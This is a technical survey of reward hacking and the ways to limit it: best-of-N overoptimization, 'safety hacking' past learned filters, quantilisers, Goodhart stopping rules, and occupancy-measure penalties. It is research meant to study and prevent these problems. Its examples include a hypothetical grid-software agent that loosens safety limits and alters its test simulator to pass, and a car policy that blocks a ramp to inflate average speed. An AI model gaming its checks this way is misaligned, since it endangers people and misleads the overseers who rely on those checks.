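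The basic theorem assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are known. If they aren't, Zhan and colleagues need a second class that contains the true transition probabilities, and data that cover the target policy's states and actions well enough to estimate them. The search for the best policy is also computationally hard in general, so they propose a practical approximation, but their theorem is about the exact search. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly calls an earlier method's penalty intractable for general function classes. That method penalises a trajectory by the largest disagreement between any two plausible rewards.

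Covering whole trajectories can take far more data than covering single steps. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the target policy always takes the first action. At any one step, the target's action is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, but over 30 steps, the target's trajectory is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely.

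Zhan and colleagues prove that single-step coverage isn't enough, even if the true reward is just a sum of rewards for each step, whatever the number of comparisons. A two-step task shows why. The agent goes left or right at each step, and the data contain only the trajectories left-right and right-left, equally often, so each action appears half the time at each step. In one possible world, every left turn is worth 1 and every right turn 0, and in another these values are swapped. Both trajectories have a return of 1 in both worlds, so people choose between them at random and the data can't distinguish the worlds. But always going left has a return of 2 in the first world and 0 in the second. As with the robot in the shower, any policy has a regret of at least 1 in one of the two worlds. If the learner could see the reward for each step, it would know which way to turn.

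Asking people to compare single actions avoids this problem, and the data then need to cover only pairs of states and actions. But this version assumes that people judge an action by the return it would lead to if the agent acted optimally afterwards, and that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

### The best of N responses

Huang and colleagues take the learned reward as given and ask how well any method can choose a response when it can sample from the reference policy and see the learned rewards. They prove that for every method and any achievable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a true reward, a learned reward with mean squared error ε², and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C, for which the regret is at least

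¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the formula gives 0.25. It matches the change-of-measure bound except for the constant, so better algorithms can't eliminate the dependence on coverage.

Best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. The error in its estimated return is therefore at most √(N · ε²). A smaller N lowers this bound but makes good responses harder to find. The next table shows this trade-off for the three kinds of response in the earlier example.

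| N | Chance of returning the overrated response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about 0.70 when N is around 1,500. The best N depends on how rare the good and overrated responses are, and a designer can't work this out from the learned reward alone.

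Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N can achieve the best possible regret, up to constant factors, if the reference policy covers every response of the comparison policy well. Good coverage on average isn't enough. They also propose InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises large departures from the reference policy (measured by chi-squared divergence) and so limits the coverage coefficient however large N is. Its regret matches their lower bound up to a constant, and increasing N doesn't make it worse. In a test on grade-school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, but InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall.

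Even with a perfect reward model, the benefits of extra samples diminish quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a setting where true rewards follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of N responses is then at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises this limit only from 3.0 to 4.3, but makes the possible error √(N · ε²) ten times as large.

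Larger samples are harmless if the reward is exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that if the true reward is 0 or 1 and can be checked for each response, best-of-N can compete with any policy that the sampling distribution approximately covers. This is encouraging for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can do the checking.

Softening the choice also helps when the reward is imperfect. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to the learned rewards before picking the highest, mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With σ as the scale of the noise, and assuming normally distributed errors in the learned reward, the regret for large N is at most a constant times

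σC + ε²/σ + √C · ε.

Adding noise makes best-of-N less able to exploit errors in the learned reward, but too much noise wastes the information in that reward. The best choice is σ = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. With ε = 0.35 and C = 2, values from one of the paper's examples, σ is about 0.25 and each term is about 0.49.

But a designer needs to know C to choose σ this way, and Jain and colleagues point out that C is unknown. The theorem also requires N to grow roughly as exp((M + ε)/σ), where M is the largest possible reward. If M is 5, this is about 2.4 billion samples. Jain and colleagues offer a second algorithm, based on InferenceTimePessimism, that avoids this exponential requirement.

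### Safety filters that are also learned

A designer might accept some loss of quality as long as the system never gives a dangerous response. A common method is to discard the responses that a learned safety model classifies as unsafe, then choose the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the safety model makes mistakes as well as the reward model. They call it "safety hacking" when the chosen response passes the safety model's filter but is unsafe.

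If 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and have higher learned rewards than any safe response, best-of-N returns one of them about 63% of the time with N = 100 and over 99% of the time with N = 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes almost certain as N grows if very high learned rewards are sufficiently more common among unsafe responses that pass the filter than among safe ones. This can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the reward model are both tiny. For any small ε, they construct a case where unsafe responses pass with probability ε and both root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε, but safety hacking is very likely once N is a few times 1/ε.

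Limiting the coverage coefficient helps here as well. Let κ now be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter when the reference policy generates them, and let C be the coefficient of the final policy relative to these filtered responses. The probability of an unsafe response differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

If κ is 1% and C is 2, the probability is at most about 11%, whatever N is. This bound limits how much selection can increase the risk, but it can't lower the filter's own error rate. An elevenfold increase is also large, and 11% would be far too high for a dangerous response.

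Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 harmful prompts, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They used a separate classifier as a stand-in for true safety. With one reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model and the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%. Their regularised method, which limits the coverage coefficient, was slightly less safe than best-of-N with the second reward model, at 8.7%.

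The measured increase in risk falls far short of the near-certainty in the theorem, partly because N was only 256 and partly because the theorem requires an unfavourable pattern of learned rewards. The pattern was favourable for the second reward model, but that result may not hold for much larger N, where the outcome depends on responses too rare to appear often in the test. The theory also covers only independent samples, and Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods that repeatedly revise a response to raise its score could increase the risk more.

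### If the true reward is outside the class

The pessimistic theorems need realisability to show that the lowest plausible return is no higher than the true return. If the class doesn't contain the true reward, more data narrow the plausible rewards to those that fit best within the wrong class. A policy's pessimistic estimate can then be higher than its true return, and the proof fails.

In the soup example, suppose parsley still improves a chilli soup by 0.1 but spoils a plain one, so the true reward of parsley soup is −0.5. A linear reward can't represent this, because it gives parsley the same value in every soup. The comparisons don't change, since nobody in the data tastes a soup with only parsley. As they accumulate, the pessimistic method estimates parsley's value at 0.1 with growing confidence, until it serves parsley soup. That soup is 0.5 worse than plain soup, so even the guarantee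 of doing no worse than the reference policy fails, and more comparisons of the same kind only increase the method's confidence.

The data seemed to cover parsley soup well because the linear theorem counts parsley in a chilli soup as evidence about parsley in any soup. The linear assumption made up for the lack of data on parsley soup itself. The coefficient of Huang and colleagues would be infinite because it treats every response separately. If a designer added a third feature for the combination of chilli and parsley, the class would contain the true reward, but the data would no longer cover parsley soup, and a pessimistic method would stay with plain soup.

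A richer class is therefore safer, but it needs more data and better coverage. If the class contains all possible rewards, the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues can be as large as the square root of the trajectory-by-trajectory ratio, which was about a billion in the coin-tossing example. For nonlinear rewards, the bound of Zhu and colleagues includes a term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons, even when their class contains the true reward. They leave open how to remove this term.

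The class may also be only slightly wrong. Huang and colleagues' results still apply, because they take the mean squared error as given, whatever its cause. If the best reward in the class has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and the coverage coefficient of a good policy is 25, the error in that policy's estimated return can be as large as 0.5. More comparisons won't reduce this error if the fitted reward is already the best in its class. The lower bound implies that any method that relies on a learned reward this inaccurate will have a regret of at least 0.125 in some cases. An incorrect model of how people choose can also leave an error that more data won't remove.

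Designers who can still obtain the true reward for some outputs may be able to correct the learned reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret after training using the error left after this correction and a coverage factor. The factor is large if the checked outputs rarely include those favoured by the trained policy, the ideal policy, or the policies between them. The paper proposes choosing which outputs to check so that the bound is small. But the factor depends on the unknown true reward, so the paper takes the worst case over a class of rewards that the designer considers possible. If the true reward is outside that class too, the designer may check the wrong outputs.

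## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

In the best-of-N example, a reward model that overrated one response in 10,000 did little harm when the system drew 100 responses but ruined the result when it drew 100,000. Only the amount of optimisation differed, so designers might accept a flawed reward and limit how hard the system optimises it.

### Picking at random from the best options

A quantiliser picks at random from the options that look best, instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer first chooses a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected proxy reward and takes them from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to a fixed share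 f. It then picks one of these in proportion to its base probability. With f = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as f shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

Dropping the other actions divides the probability of each remaining action by f, so no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. If an action's true reward is its proxy reward minus a hidden, non-negative cost, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost depends on. MIRI gives the example of a system that trades shares without accounting for whether it crashes the market. If human traders would cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of their trades would cause one at most once in 10,000 trades.

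Writing c for the base distribution's expected cost, we get

true return ≥ average proxy reward of the top share − c/f.

In the best-of-N example, the reference policy is the base distribution. The reward model's only error is overrating one response by 1, so c is 0.0001.

| Top share f | Average learned reward | Largest possible cost, c/f | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
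| 1% | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.11% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The bound is exact here because the overrated response is always in the top share. A share of 0.11% is just large enough to include all the good responses, and its true return of 0.82 beats best-of-N's peak of 0.70. As with the best N, though, a designer can't find this share from the learned reward alone. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilising is the best choice if some fairly common actions do much better than imitation, and that imitating is better otherwise.

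Taylor also showed that quantilisers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. A quantiliser maximises proxy reward while giving no action more than 1/f times its base probability. It does this by raising the actions with the highest proxy reward to that limit, best first, until the probabilities add up to 1.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people regularly take harmful actions, a tenfold increase in harm may be unacceptable. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the bound weakens with each step. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound provides almost no protection if the harm depends on the whole sequence.

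A system that aims only for "good enough" results might also build a maximiser to get them. A quantiliser will probably not do this if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing over to a maximiser.

### When corrupt states are rare

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses quantilisation to bound regret without needing a model of what people would do. The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

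The bound assumes that at most q of the n states are corrupt. It also assumes the "easy" environment described earlier, which has no traps and lets the agent stay put. In that environment, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ.

If high readings are as common as high rewards, at least (1 − δ)n states have a reading of δ or more. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. Let x = q/n be the corrupt fraction and u = 1 − δ the smallest possible share of states that qualify. The agent's chance of picking a corrupt state is at most x/u, and any other choice gives a true reward of at least 1 − u per step. The average true reward is therefore at least

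(1 − u)(1 − x/u) = 1 + x − (u + x/u).

A small u means higher readings but a greater chance of corruption. The sum u + x/u is smallest at u = √x, where it equals 2√x. The average true reward is then at least 1 − 2√x + x, or (1 − √x)². No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √x)².

If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, √x is about 0.032 and the regret is at most about 0.06. With 10,000 states, the agent would pick from at least 316 states with readings above 0.968, at most ten of them corrupt.

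The bound on the quantiliser's regret rises quickly as corruption becomes more common, from 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt to 0.75 if 25% are. It is still a large improvement on the Bayesian agents. In an environment with a hundred states, two of them corrupt, those agents could lose 0.99 per step, while the quantiliser would lose at most 0.26.

Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimiser prefers. It would not help if they were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first makes a slow sort very unlikely, even if an adversary chose the list.

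This guarantee applies to the average over the agent's random choices, so an agent that picks one state and stays there forever could still be unlucky. In the example with 10,000 states, such an agent has up to a 3.2% chance of earning nothing.

Most environments do not let an agent collect high rewards by standing still. Sampling from all policies with high observed returns would not help if many of them passed through the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore divide rewarding states into separate groups, each of which provides the reward for one policy. The agent picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy for that state's group.

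If each policy earns an average observed reward of at least δ from its own group, the regret per step is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/m), where m is the number of states in these groups. For a robot that spends 90% of its time travelling between rewarding states, δ can't exceed 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9 even if nothing is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues propose this agent only for theoretical purposes, because it would have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

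### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

Reinforcement learning algorithms often include some randomness. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it chooses an action at random. A soft-max agent gives every action a nonzero probability, which rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. Neither has a bound comparable to the quantiliser's.

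Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to a room where the true and observed rewards are both 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a shower where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 prefers the shower and reaches the other room only when it chooses that one action at random, which is 0.1% of the time. A soft-max agent gives that action less than a 1% chance at any setting, because its estimated value is lower than the others'. A quantiliser that accepts observed rewards of 0.9 or more picks the room or the shower with equal probability, so its average true reward is 0.45.

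The quantiliser does better because it randomises over states rather than actions, so its result depends on how the designer defines a state. If the robot's state also recorded which of 99 taps it had turned on in the shower, there would be 99 corrupt states and only one good one, and the quantiliser would do no better than choosing actions at random. A designer who assumes that few states are corrupt is therefore making an assumption about how states are defined as well as about the robot's sensors.

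Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilisers on the small grid where Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Soft-max | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilisers generally did much better than the soft-max agent, though their results varied widely between runs. The grid does not meet the theorem's conditions, since most tiles have a reward of only 0.1. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, an agent that chose the goal and the corrupt tile equally often would have scored about 0.45. The measured value of 0.05 implies that the agent ended up on the corrupt tile far more often than the theory's agent would.

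### How true return can rise and then fall

Most training gradually improves a single policy rather than sampling from a list of options, so a natural way to limit optimisation is to stop early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. For instance, exam results may reflect what students know until the students have a strong enough reason to cheat.

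Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. In a finite MDP, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The proxy return increases in one direction through this shape, and the true return increases in another. Steepest ascent always moves in the direction within the polytope that raises the proxy return fastest.

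Inside the polytope, steepest ascent can follow the proxy's own direction. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true return rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. Steepest ascent then follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. This new direction may lower the true return.

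Suppose a robot decides whether to sweep the floor and whether to polish a vase. The proxy gives 2 for sweeping and 1 for polishing. The true reward gives 3 for sweeping but −1 for polishing, because the robot often breaks the vase. The two reward directions are 45° apart. A policy consists of two probabilities, so the polytope is a square, and training starts at its centre.

| Stage of training | Probability of sweeping | Probability of polishing | Proxy return | True return |
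|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Path reaches an edge | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Proxy maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Until the path reaches the edge, the benefit of extra sweeping outweighs the damage from extra polishing. After that, the robot already sweeps every time, so it can raise its proxy return only by polishing more.

In a larger problem, the path may hit many faces and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy return per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, and a fall in true return becomes more likely as training continues. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path.

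### A rule for stopping

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. (Angles here count only differences that can affect how a reward ranks policies.) Some reward within that angle will fall during a training step exactly when the step makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy. This gives a test that needs only the proxy: stop at policy A before the first step, to policy B, for which

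[J₁(B) − J₁(A)] / ‖d_B − d_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

Here J₁ is the proxy return, d_A and d_B are the two occupancy measures, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the part of the proxy that affects the ranking of policies. The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance. The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, so it continues training when it should stop.

For the sweeping robot, ‖R₁‖ is √5, or about 2.24, if we measure distance in the square. With θ = 45°, training should stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below 1.58. This gain is 2.24 until the path reaches the edge and 1 afterwards, so training stops at the edge, where the true return peaks.

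Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. The worst case covers all rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance does not keep falling, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents any fall in true return. They also describe a method that searches all policies for the best worst-case return, much as pessimistic reward learning does.

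Skalse and colleagues showed that an imperfect proxy is almost always hackable when the agent can choose freely among policies. The stopping rule avoids this problem by restricting how training can change the policy, but it does not guarantee small regret. The best policy, always sweeping and never polishing, has a true return of 3, so stopping at the edge leaves a regret of 0.75. Stopping can also be unnecessary. If people liked polished vases and polishing had a true reward of 1, the rule with θ = 45° would still stop at the edge and lose 0.25.

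Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments with randomly generated rewards, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Calculating the exact path of steepest ascent would have taken too long, so they used two training methods that approximate it. The true return peaked and then fell in about a fifth of runs without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early often meant losing a lot of true reward.

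| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated MDPs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover the two training methods. Stopping early lost almost no reward in at least half of the runs with randomly generated MDPs, as the median shows. But the worst run in every environment lost almost all the available reward. Some other runs ended with more true reward than full training would have given. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

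The guarantee depends on θ, the bound on the angle. If θ is too large, training is still safe but stops sooner than necessary. If θ is too small, the rule may provide no protection. A designer who thought the robot's proxy was within 20° of the true reward would let training continue until the gain fell below 0.76. But the gain never falls below 1, so the robot would end up polishing the vase every time. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of true reward.

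### When competence is the danger

Early stopping prevents a fall in true return, but that fall might be small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a highly capable agent with a fixed objective does much worse than one that acts at random. The objectives are "consequentialist", meaning they reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. The designer fixes a proxy without knowing the environment, and the agent maximises that proxy with full knowledge of the environment.

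Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two uninformed ones. One follows a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It would probably fall over, achieving nothing but doing little harm. The other knows its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, so it might rearrange the world in ways that people would hate. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, which lies between the values these two agents achieve.

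One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and the code passes simulated safety tests. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get any code change accepted. A very capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit. It could reduce outages by loosening those limits, then alter the simulator so that the code still passed its tests. This could cause a disastrous blackout. The designer could rule out this plan after noticing it, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

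Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ D / p.

The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome: the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. D depends on the threshold v and on b, the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation:

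D = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

To see why p matters, imagine that outcomes fall into a million groups and that only one group will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in most of them. If no group reveals anything about another, this takes about a million times as much information as picking out one good outcome.

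With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two clips provides at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, or at least 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be far larger for a coding agent, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. This seems hard to justify from the formula. Suppose an agent maximising an arbitrary reward had a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome with a true reward of 1, and otherwise got 0. Then b would be about 0.000016 and D only about 7 bits, so most of the requirement has to come from p.

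The theorem also assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of the other outcomes' rewards and of which outcomes the agent can achieve. Learning that one blackout was bad would then give the agent no information about whether the next would be. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward. In that version, p is the chance of reaching a group. If people cared only about whether the grid stayed up, a capable agent could probably keep it up in most environments, so p would be close to 1 and a few bits would be enough.

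They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much, because an agent that cannot reach one outcome probably cannot reach similar ones either. This is plausible for nearly identical outcomes, but less so for broad categories such as "no blackout". How much the theorem matters for real systems therefore depends on how well a learned reward generalises to outcomes nobody has judged.

Simple or random behaviour is safe partly by definition. Marklund and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy, which therefore can't count as catastrophic. This makes sense for an agent that has to write acceptable code before it can do any damage. It makes less sense for one that already controls a moving car, where random steering could be as bad as pursuing an arbitrary goal, leaving no room for a threshold between the two.

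They also prove that limited optimisation can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be a policy chosen at random from the best uninformed ones. The agent then chooses the distribution over policies, P, that maximises

λ × (expected proxy return) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The KL divergence penalises departures from P₀, and a larger λ allows more optimisation. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true return, there is a proxy and a λ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy, however little information the proxy contains. The improvement may be tiny, because the agent can choose only among policies that were already among the best uninformed ones. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, and does not identify which λ a designer should use.

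## Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy and ask how far a new policy can move from it before a higher proxy return no longer guarantees a higher true return. That distance depends on how strongly the proxy and the true reward correlate on the reference policy's behaviour.

### Proxies that work on familiar behaviour

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. People want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The proxy is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive as people do. But a car trained to maximise average speed stops on the ramp and stays there. Highway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rises, but the drivers stuck behind the stopped car never arrive.

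Laidlaw and colleagues think that designers usually choose a reward with typical behaviour in mind. They therefore define a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Under these definitions, the negative of the true reward isn't a proxy, and a mediocre policy doesn't count as reward hacking if its true return is higher than the reference policy's.

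This condition is much easier to meet than unhackability because the proxy can be wrong by any amount in states the reference policy never visits. The condition still excludes one world from each mirrored pair in the No Free Lunch theorem, since a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward has a correlation of −0.6 with the reversed reward.

A learned reward meets the definition if it is accurate enough on the reference policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. But when that variance is small, even rare errors can lower the correlation substantially. In the earlier best-of-N example, the reward model was wrong about only one response in 10,000, yet the correlation was about 0.73 because nearly all the other responses had the same true reward.

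### From correlation to a bound on true return

To derive the bound, first scale each occupancy measure so that its entries add up to 1. Then standardise both rewards: subtract the reference policy's average and divide by the standard deviation on its behaviour. Call the standardised true reward T and the standardised proxy U. The proxy splits into two parts,

U = rT + W,

where rT follows the true reward and W is the remainder. On the reference policy's behaviour, W has an average of 0, a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with T.

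Under a new policy, the average of T is the policy's true gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and the average of U is its proxy gain. Therefore

proxy gain = r × true gain + average of W.

A policy can raise its proxy return without any true gain by seeking out pairs where W is high. How much it can gain this way depends on how far its occupancy measure d moves from the reference policy's, d₀. Since W averages 0 under d₀, its average under d is

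Σ (d − d₀) · W = Σ [(d − d₀) / √d₀] · [√d₀ · W].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² · √(1 − r²), where

χ² = Σ (d − d₀)² / d₀

is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus 1. Substituting this limit and solving for the true gain gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r,

which is the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues.

Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 0.25. The square root is then √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.4. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 0.17 standard deviations. A proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees only that the policy is no worse than the reference policy, and a smaller gain doesn't guarantee even that.

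In the best-of-N example, always giving the good response guarantees a true reward of at least about 0.65 and actually earns 0.90. Always giving the overrated response guarantees at least −0.09 and actually earns 0. The reference policy earns 0.50, so a designer who picked the option with the highest guaranteed value would pick the good response, as the pessimistic method did.

A weaker correlation doesn't strengthen the guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to U shows that the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². In the example with r = 0.6, that limit is 0.5, so even the largest possible proxy gain guarantees a true gain of only 0.17. To guarantee any improvement, a policy's proxy gain must be more than √(1 − r²) times the largest possible proxy gain. That threshold is 80% of the largest possible gain when r is 0.6 and 44% when r is 0.9.

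Some environments don't allow this. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. A method that maximises the bound then cannot improve it by leaving the reference policy, so the method is safe but useless, like the lazy method. For every r there is also an example where maximising the bound gives the best possible policy, so the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the method will be useful.

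The bound also requires the new policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, because χ² is otherwise infinite. This rules out any improvement that depends on trying something entirely new. The theorem compares the new policy with the reference policy, so it guarantees small regret only if the reference policy was already nearly optimal.

Overestimating r removes the protection. Suppose a designer believes r is 0.9 when it is 0.6. With χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.3 appears to guarantee a true gain of about 0.09. But because r is 0.6, the true return could be 0.14 standard deviations below the reference policy's.

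### Why the penalty covers visited states

The bound suggests maximising

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Developers of language models already subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but theirs compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states and actions that the policies actually reach.

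The difference matters when small changes accumulate. Suppose a robot starts in a good room and has a 1% chance of leaving it for good at each step. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the room. If a new policy raises the chance of leaving to 2%, that share falls to about a third. The KL divergence between the action probabilities at each step is only 0.004, but the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.11. If the chance of leaving and 1 − γ are both a hundred times smaller, the change in action probabilities is also about a hundred times smaller, but the share of discounted time in the room still falls from about a half to about a third.

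Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement, whatever its scale. In their glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy looks almost the same at each step, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equal if each response counts as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations, because an early action affects what the model sees later.

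### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and language

Calculating occupancy measures directly is impractical in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the new policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. They train a second network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs and use its output to estimate the ratio. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating this network and training the new policy on the proxy reward minus the penalty.

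They tested it in the traffic simulation and two others. In one, the agent sets lockdown levels during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the other, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts keeping insulin costs low ahead of the patient's health. The reference policies imitate, respectively, a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and an existing insulin controller.

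The fourth test trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five runs (higher is better), using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
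| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on visited pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | As for actions |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visited pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | As for actions |
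| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. Penalising action probabilities prevented it but barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The chi-squared penalty on visited state-action pairs closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. A version that compares only states did somewhat better in the pandemic simulation, and there KL (−10.24) did better than chi-squared (−10.68).

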